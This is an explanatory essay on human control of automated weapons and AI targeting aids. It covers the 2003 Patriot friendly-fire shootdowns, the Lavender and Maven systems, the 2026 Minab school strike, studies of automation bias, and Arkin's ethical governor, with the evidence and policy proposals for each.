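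How long a crew has to object depends on the target's speed and distance. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers 25 kilometres in about 25 seconds. For the Tornado, the British board put the Patriot crew's decision time at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different stages of the engagement. Either is very short if the crew can check the computer's answer only by radioing other units.

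### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit the second of two RAF Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot, Kevin Main, had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. Main and the navigator, Dave Williams, died instantly.

The descent made the aircraft fit the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many such missiles available around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew in the van, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply.

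Both the Tornado and the Patriot battery had IFF problems. The Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures did not set off a cockpit warning. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Scharre writes that the battery could not have seen the Tornado's signal even if it had been working. The Ministry of Defence summary contradicts this, since the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

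The battery also had no data link, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it reached its battalion by voice through a neighbouring battery. Scharre adds that the officer in charwas a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training, who asked the other units by radio whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might not have been in a position to see it. The lieutenant decided to fire. Both accounts describe the launch as the crew's decision, which fits semi-automatic mode.

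DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a wrongly classified friendly aircraft. The rules let the crew shoot at anti-radiation missiles, and the crew's main evidence that the aircraft was one came from the computer.

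Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board thought the computer would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to engage early, and a crew that waits when the target really is an anti-radiation missile may lose its radar.

### The F-16

A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon that Patriot's software had mistaken the Tornado for. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

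The public record on this incident is thin. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weak source but the one that mentions the battery's operating mode, reports that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to veto a launch. Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) carried a different explanation for the crew's escape, from an unnamed US official who told AFP that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. It remains unclear how the computer had classified the F-16 and whether its IFF was working. A radar lock does not prove that the battery was about to fire.

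The pilot also had trouble classifying a target. The Defense Science Board describes the incident as an attack on a battery that the pilot believed to be an enemy missile site. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, thought the pilot might have believed this and told the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot had done the right thing. Some aircrews had less sympathy for the Army. In Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, an F-16 pilot complains that Patriots had regularly been locking on to their aircraft and notes that the batteries now had one fewer radar.

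### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shooting, the Army tried to give its crews a chance to recheck targets before firing. It ordered them to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone switched it to ready. Crews could still use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, because these left less time to respond and nobody expected the computer to confuse them with aircraft.

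On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 over south-central Iraq after a bombing mission when the screens of a Patriot battery named Echo, on the ground below, showed a ballistic missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the fullest account of what the battery's crew saw. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion before the incident but relied on unnamed Army sources for the shooting itself. They said the display showed a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on Echo's own position, and a marking that meant several batteries were tracking the missile. Battalion headquarters also had the missile on screen.

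With seconds left, an officer at headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But Echo was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so it fired two interceptors as soon as the launchers were ready. The standby rule was meant to add human approval, but the officer gave that approval without realizing it. The crew could have opened a data page showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked it.

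There was probably no ballistic missile. Hawley and Scharre both attribute the track to electromagnetic interference, and Scharre suggests that it came from another Patriot radar, since the batteries were strung out along the road to Baghdad and their beams may have overlapped. If that is right, detection by several batteries was poor confirmation of a missile, because the overlap between them may have created the track. The interceptors flew to where the missile should have been, detected White's jet with their own radar seekers and hit it. The jet was answering IFF and appeared on Patriot's screens as an aircraft, but IFF protected only the jet's own track, and the system was firing at the track identified as a missile.

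NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command instead found that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but its summary did not explain either finding. The accounts will be hard to reconcile because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

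### What the investigators blamed

The RAF board named the Tornado's faulty IFF and the planning of the airspace as contributing factors, along with the criteria, the ROE and the battery's isolation. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could not use it because they did not know theirs had failed.

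The Defense Science Board examined the whole air defence network and found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft also lacked the links to routinely share and match their tracks, though commanders tended to assume that they did so. The panel also criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation. Heavy missile attacks would require it, but in Iraq the batteries faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

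Hawley, whom the Army asked to study the incidents, thought the problem was many years old. Prewar tests had shown that Patriot's software misclassified targets, but neither software upgrades nor training fully addressed this. Crews learned a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army's board of inquiry criticized the training as rote drill and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what the Army taught them.

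According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but units in Kuwait were not told. In Kuwait, weeks before White's death, Riggs watched an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there said they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18.

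Investigators cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. After the F/A-18 shooting, however, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers readied, because that officer could have aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. Scharre writes that nobody was found at fault in either case, which is hard to reconcile with the recommendation unless the Army rejected it. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, and that White's father did not hold the soldiers responsible.

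### Two out of eleven

US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Friendly fire therefore made up 18 percent of their engagements, a rate the Army found unacceptable. Scharre puts the rate at 25 percent by including the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot unit fired a missile. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 sorties.

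The 18 percent is a poor measure of how accurately Patriot classified aircraft, because it depends on how many missiles Iraq happened to fire. With the same two mistakes and a different number of real targets, the share would have been:

| Ballistic missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft hit | Friendly share of engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 9 (the actual number) | 2 | 18% |
| 50 | 2 | 4% |
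| 200 | 2 | 1% |

The Defense Science Board similarly argued that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error per observation could result in a death. Eleven engagements are also too few for a reliable rate. If they were independent, the long-run share that hit friendly aircraft could plausibly be between about 2 and 52 percent.

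The sortie figure makes Patriot look safer than it was, though, because many of those flights may never have passed a battery at a height and angle that could confuse it. The figure also leaves out the mistakes that people caught. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, and crews must have held fire on nearly all of them. Neither number shows whether automatic mode is more dangerous than human approval, since one shooting involved a deliberate launch and the other an automatic one.

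Patriot also had benefits. None of the nine missiles it engaged did any damage or killed anyone, and commanders had feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads. Crews held fire against six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Computers are well suited to predicting impact points when the track is real, but for Echo, the same kind of calculation made a nonexistent missile look more convincing.

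### Fixes and later incidents

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. In 2017 the Air Force still held engagement authority for Patriot.

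The RAF's reviewing commander recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army increased oversight of firing decisions, added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It also tried out a battalion-level coordination centre, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis ship, so that the decision would no longer rest with two people in a van.

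The Army tested the centre in 2006 together with new software meant to correct the problems of 2003. Friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, Hawley reports. A later upgrade was meant to help Patriot tell friendly from enemy aircraft and gave operators new touch-screen displays, according to Shephard Media's *US successfully tests Patriot system*. But the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, assessed that version in 2017 and found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, the same finding as in three earlier rounds of tests.

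The 2026 war with Iran brought new friendly-fire losses in the Gulf region, but the evidence so far does not point to Patriot. On 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences without naming a weapon. Early findings pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to AirData News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*. On 4 December, an American F-16 went down after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Phillips, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, 2026). If these early accounts are correct, aircrews can make the same mistake as a Patriot crew on the ground.

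### Training, time and a second source

Better training might have prevented at least one of the 2003 shootings. An officer who remembered that Echo was in automatic mode would not have readied the launchers as a precaution. A lieutenant who had practised spotting false alarms might have waited a little longer before firing at the Tornado. Crews with the existing training could also overrule the computer. About 100 miles south of Echo, another battery's screen relabelled White's flight leader as a ballistic missile, and headquarters ordered a launch. The officers there had more time, examined the flight data and held fire. The next day Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and was authorised to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

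These two stories come from Riggs's unnamed sources, so they call for some caution. If they are right, the crews' formal training had not changed. One crew had more time, and the other had just learned that the computer could be badly wrong. Both stories suggest that telling crews about known faults and giving them a quick way to see the speed and height behind a label would be a cheaper fix than a longer course.

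Hawley doubted that training alone could have been enough. Operators who supervise an automated system have nothing to respond to most of the time, and they lose the skills they need in an emergency. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Simulators help less than one might hope, because extreme situations are hard to train for. After 35 years with Patriot, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for this work, and thought it in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

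The unit in the 2006 test had not met its training goals either, so the test cannot show that good training fails, and it supports this view less than it seems to. Together with the 2017 assessment, though, it suggests that the Army had trouble providing good training for well over a decade. Hawley and Scharre contrast this with the Navy, whose Aegis crews practise constantly at sea. Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing like the Vincennes shooting had happened on an Aegis ship since. The later Gettysburg case makes the comparison less favourable to the Navy.

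The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a data link, which no amount of training could have replaced. They had a symbol, a missing IFF reply and a few inconclusive answers over the radio. A person in that position can approve or refuse an engagement but has little basis for rejecting the machine's classification, and refusing at random would let real missiles through. A veto is more useful when the person holding it has evidence that did not pass through the same classifier, and enough time to examine it. Hawley observes that officials considered the requirement for "positive human control" over such systems met even when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

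Mistakenly shooting down an ally does not in itself breach the legal duty of distinction, which protects civilians, but an airliner with a dead transponder might have fitted the same broad criteria. A crew with one minute and no data link can feasibly do very little to verify a target, whereas the commanders who sent the battery into action without its communications equipment had more time and more options.

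The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions, which would slow the system down. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot, and would keep automatic mode for such attacks. The two positions are compatible if commanders choose the mode to suit the conditions and reconsider that choice when conditions change. In Iraq, Patriot units chose the mode by type of threat, and kept automatic mode for ballistic missiles even though some units had been seeing false missiles on their screens for weeks.

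## When people approve targets that a machine suggests

A Patriot crew had a minute or less to judge a label on a screen. Headquarters staff usually have longer, and in recent wars they have begun using software to help find targets. The software proposes a target, a person approves it, and an aircraft or missile crew carries out the strike. In principle, this leaves the commander with nearly all the judgement that rules of engagement (ROE) call for. Most of the public evidence on how people use that judgement comes from Israel's war in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

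### From sensor data to a strike

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use the term decision-support system for software whose suggestions a human expert can accept or reject. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the platform draws on many data feeds, including target-recognition software from the same Pentagon programme.

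Maven combines enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An analyst or the software then nominates a possible target from that picture. Analysts check what the object is, lawyers consider whether an attack would be legal, and a commander approves or rejects the nomination. For an approved target, Maven can suggest which unit should strike, from what direction and with which munition. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that planning a strike this way takes minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take.

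Maven doesn't count as an autonomous weapon as long as a person approves each target and a crew launches the missile. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that public debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, although other military uses of AI can also endanger civilians. If reviewers approved everything the software proposed, the result for people near the target would be much the same as with an autonomous weapon, but limits written only for autonomous weapons would not apply.

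Some of the ROE can still go into the software as numbers. For example, a commander can set the minimum score a suggestion needs before staff may act on it, which turns positive identification into a measurable limit. But the limit is only as reliable as the score. Air Force Times mentions a targeting AI that was right 25 percent of the time while giving its answers a confidence score of 90 percent. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent of the time in snow, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts.

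### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza, had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants whom the army could kill (Abraham, 2024). The main sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Conversation describes two other systems from +972's reporting. Habsora, or "the Gospel", proposes buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts the military when a person Lavender has marked returns home, often to a family.

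The officers' most serious claims are about how people reviewed the names. According to the passage quoted in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer called the reviewers a "rubber stamp" and said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male. +972 put the list at up to 37,000 people and the error rate at about 10 percent. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, notes that these figures remain disputed.

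According to Nordot, the sources also said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking Hamas member and up to 100 in an attack on a commander. They cited the destruction of an apartment block on 31 October 2023 as an example of the higher figure.

The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and described the article's figures as "baseless in fact". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues write that the article's claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted in their ROE.

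Both sides agree that the system existed and helped staff choose targets. The figures for review times, the error rate and casualty limits come from unnamed officers, and the military denies them. Many later articles repeat the 20-second review time, but most of them rely on the same reporting and add little to it. Neither side has released records that outsiders could check.

If the officers were right, the review could not have caught most of the mistakes that mattered. Checking that a target is male would stop an attack on a woman whom the software had wrongly marked, but would let through any man marked in error. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so this isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, but it suggests how much work the reviewers would have had to do.

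On Kahn and colleagues' reading, the problem starts with an earlier decision. If commanders chose a confidence level knowing that one name in ten would be wrong, a reviewer could follow the ROE perfectly and still approve attacks on the wrong people. The reported casualty limits raise a similar problem because they depend on rank, while a low-ranking member's importance may change greatly from one day to the next.

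### The opening of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces, with the help of Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Just Security describes the first day's total as ten times what the military could have processed before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

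Accounts differ on what language models contributed. The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, while Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarizes documents. A Pentagon official later said in a sworn declaration that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Even a model that only writes summaries can affect a decision if it leaves out a doubt recorded in the original document.

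A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more review than that, because many people can work at once and planners had studied some of the targets for years. Giving every target a fresh ten-minute check that day would have required seven teams working around the clock. The Pentagon has not said how much time reviewers had. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approved strikes (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*).

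### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 deaths. Bloomberg later counted more than 150, including 123 children, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). By March, military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible. But in July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted the blame or formally released any findings.

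The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared in satellite images between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Air Force Times cites. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), drawing on US coverage of the investigation, reported that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

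Several people could have stopped the strike. The base was a fixed target, and Albergotti's sources said it had probably been on a list that Central Command built over decades and military lawyers examined. Reviewers would normally have checked it again one or two days before the attack, but they had little reason to doubt the entry if they did not compare new images with old ones. The sources blamed people, not AI. Albergotti argues that software might even have prevented the strike, because a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

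Later reports complicated this account. In July, CNN reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources told CNN that the commanders bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators also blamed too much reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to ifeng. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

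These accounts are compatible. One system contained warnings that commanders bypassed, another contained the analyst's note, and some staff assumed that a third would flag any problem. But the accounts rely heavily on anonymous officials, and no public evidence shows that an AI model chose the school.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The duty to verify a target applies whether a person or a program proposed it, and here the information was available years before the attack. Human approval did not help because the people who approved the target relied on the same old entry.

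An encoded constraint might have. In plain words, it could have read:

*If nobody has verified what this target is within the past year, do not send it for approval.*

To apply the rule, the software only has to compare the date on a target's file with the current date. CNN's account suggests that the software already had a similar check, but it produced only a warning, which commanders could ignore. A hard block would have prevented a strike on the school, but also on every other target whose file was out of date, including many real bases. The ROE could instead let a named senior officer lift the block for a particular target and require that officer to record the reason. Commanders in a hurry could still override the block too easily, but they would have to do so one target at a time.

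### More time or better evidence

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, among the witnesses for a hearing on the same subject. Feldstein told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value military targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

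A House bill from July 2026 would require human oversight or approval for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons and make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The crew that shot down the RAF Tornado in 2003 lacked a second source. At Minab, though, the outdated database entry was itself a non-AI source, so a commander could have met this requirement and still hit the school. Requiring a recent source that did not draw on the same file would be more useful.

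Just Security reviewed six Senate bills and found that most of them treat human judgement as the main safeguard, but none specifies how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. One of the stronger provisions, in Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. This would catch cases that the software rates as uncertain, but not mistakes that it rates with high confidence.

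The Cove proposes procedures for officers who may have to approve an AI suggestion in 90 seconds. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item. A second officer would have to approve any strike above a set level of risk. The legal officer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful and, if the tool comes from an ally, whether Australia's own ROE allow the strike. The ROE question matters because a shared tool may reflect the ally's rules, and a person who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether it does.

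The legal officer in The Cove's scenario has 30 seconds to advise, which would leave six seconds for each of the five proposed questions.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden.

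In most rounds, participants received a suggestion after answering and could change their minds. The researchers varied whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the suggestion was correct. In the control rounds, participants received no suggestion and could not revise their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. A short introductory course could make operators worse at this task before further training makes them better, though the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and experience and did not train anyone.

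Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study aged 25 or under who had attended university. The results below for wrong advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer.

| Result | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
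| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most relevant to targeting because, unlike the second, it excludes trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. It also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

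The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who kept an answer that the AI agreed with. The number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that the figure does not distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

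The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and the public had taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets are also not experienced targeting officers. Kahn and colleagues mention earlier surveys in which military personnel trusted AI and held conservative views on how to use and supervise it, but these surveys measured attitudes rather than mistakes.

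The test was also easier than real target review in one important way, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. A reviewer who receives a target from Maven sees the suggestion first. Forces could copy the experiment by hiding the software's label until the reviewer has looked at the image, though this would slow them down somewhat. Better software won't necessarily remove the need for this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

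### Human judgement under fire

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for human judgement by describing a mistake. In August 2009 the platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst and had taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls immediately telling the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

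Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, but opposes letting AI make the decision. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simple. In a city, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from the context. Ramos argues that a machine only compares the image with patterns it has learned, and that more data and computing power will not enable it to make that inference.

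The distinction between open ocean and a city street is well supported, and it matches where forces have used autonomous weapons so far. The claim that machines will never be able to make such judgements is weaker, because AI systems are improving quickly and one firefight can't show what they will never be able to do.

The opposing case begins with the same firefight. People under fire misidentify targets, as the Vincennes crew did when they thought a climbing airliner was diving. They also get tired and may act from anger after seeing friends killed or wounded. A machine doesn't get tired or seek revenge, and it can hold fire until it is shot at if its orders require that. Ramos's platoon had been fighting for most of a day, so fatigue may have contributed, though Ramos doesn't blame it and nothing in the account suggests anger.

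But a machine without these weaknesses could still have made Ramos's mistake. The intercepts matched what the snipers and the machine-gun team reported, and software given only that information would probably have reached the same conclusion. Knowing the exact position of every Ranger would have helped more, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Automation also doesn't always remove the effects of anger. If a commander sets a loose threshold in anger after a bloody attack, the software applies it to every later target until someone changes the setting.

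To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to give the same cases to people alone, to software alone, and to people working with software. They would need to know the right answers and count both the civilians each group selected as targets and the real threats it missed. The cases should include cluttered streets, and some of the participants should be experienced officers who have gone a night without sleep. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require part of this comparison, because AI systems for using force would have to make no more errors than trained human operators.

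Forces could also test reviewers during real operations by adding known false targets to the queue, with a safeguard to prevent any strike on them. The share of these that reviewers reject would show whether they are checking. The overall rejection rate can't show this, because a 99 percent approval rate could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers aren't looking.

The number of strikes matters as well as the error rate. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can be safer on average even if their accidents attract more attention, but adds that automation makes more strikes possible. If software halved the rate of wrongful strikes but let a force carry out ten times as many strikes, the force would carry out five times as many wrongful ones.

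Very little of this evidence is public, and some of it may not exist. A draft amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June would require a report on false positives and on whether any AI system had selected targets without human confirmation. When Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, asked about a US strike that killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 for which it had used AI.

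## Ronald Arkin's ethical governor: software that can refuse to fire

The rules inside Aegis and Patriot dealt with speed, height and radio replies, not with hospitals or surrendering soldiers. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software to store parts of the law of war and a mission's rules of engagement, check every proposed attack against them, and block any that broke them. He named it the ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a safe speed.

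The US Army Research Office paid for the work, a three-year project that began in 2006. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the project's final report, lists two aims, which were to survey opinion on lethal robots and to build an ethical code into a robot's controller. Arkin published the overall design in a 2007 technical report, then built a prototype of the governor with two students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan.

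### Why a machine might obey the law better

Arkin hoped for robots that, in the words of the final report, "can perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions".

The most specific argument for this concerns self-defence. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) note that soldiers who kill civilians often claim self-defence. A soldier at a checkpoint may die if he waits to find out whether an approaching car holds a bomb or a family. A robot in the same position risks only its own destruction, so its designers can make it prioritise civilians over its own survival. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan concede that nothing guarantees designers will do this, but argue that they must if the robot is to be ethical.

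This advantage shrinks when people depend on the robot for protection. If soldiers are standing behind it at the checkpoint, waiting puts them at risk, and Arkin and colleagues would let a robot use force to defend them. Aegis and Patriot exist mainly to protect people, so removing their operators would leave much of the pressure to fire early.

### From a proposed attack to a decision

The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. In the prototype, a simulated drone's controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. The designers made the controller this aggressive so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

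When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first turns data from the drone's sensors, the mission orders and outside intelligence into short statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "target is near a medical facility". It then retrieves its active constraints. Each has a type, an origin, an explanation in ordinary language, an on-off flag, and a logical condition made up of those statements. Constraints from the law of war and the standing ROE stay in a long-term store, and changing them takes permission from two people. The ROE for one mission go into a short-term store.

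A constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. The test for an attack is:

λ ≥ τ, and c(ρ) is false for every c in F, and c(ρ) is true for at least one c in O

Here ρ is the proposed attack. The perception system assigns the target to a class, such as combatant, and λ is its certainty about that class. The threshold τ is the minimum certainty for the class, which people set before the mission. F is the set of active prohibitions ("forbidden") and O is the set of active obligations. For any constraint c, c(ρ) is true if the condition written in that constraint holds for the attack. In plain words:

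*If the target's identity is certain enough, and no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation calls for force, then go on to choose a weapon. Otherwise do not fire.*

The threshold τ expresses positive identification as a number. If the target falls short of it, the drone can manoeuvre to get a better look. If a prohibition applies, the governor blocks the weapon, the drone continues its mission, and the planning software and the operator receive the reason. The robot alerts friendly forces to take a prisoner if the target has surrendered or is wounded.

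Requiring an obligation before the robot can fire is unusual, because the law of war forbids some attacks and leaves commanders free not to carry out the rest. Arkin and colleagues wanted the mission's ROE to state which targets the robot must attack, because they thought "permissibility alone is inadequate". A robot with an empty list of obligations could therefore never fire. If the ROE don't cover a situation, the software must hold fire, which matches the restrictive approach of the Sanremo handbook.

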